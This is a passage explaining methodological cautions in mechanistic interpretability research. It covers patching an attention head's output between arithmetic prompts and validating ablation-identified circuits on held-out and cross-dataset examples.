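Necessity and successful restoration do not establish what a component represents. Quirke tested whether the head signals addition or subtraction by copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but copying from a prompt that required the same operation raised it by 1.338. The head's output did not make the model switch operations, and the head seems to carry general information about the prompt.

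#### New inputs

The components whose ablation does the most damage in a small sample rank highest partly by chance, so their measured effect will tend to shrink on new examples. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units on half of their sentence pairs and measured the damage on the other half. Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples to find each circuit and 200 others to test it.

The two halves of a split dataset still share quirks, such as a common format. Bair and colleagues went further by using two datasets. Ablating the heads they found using GSM8K word problems lowered the score on a plain arithmetic test by 60.2 points, and ablating the heads they found using plain arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. The two sets of five heads had only two in common, so the effect of ablation transferred between datasets better than the exact shortlist did.
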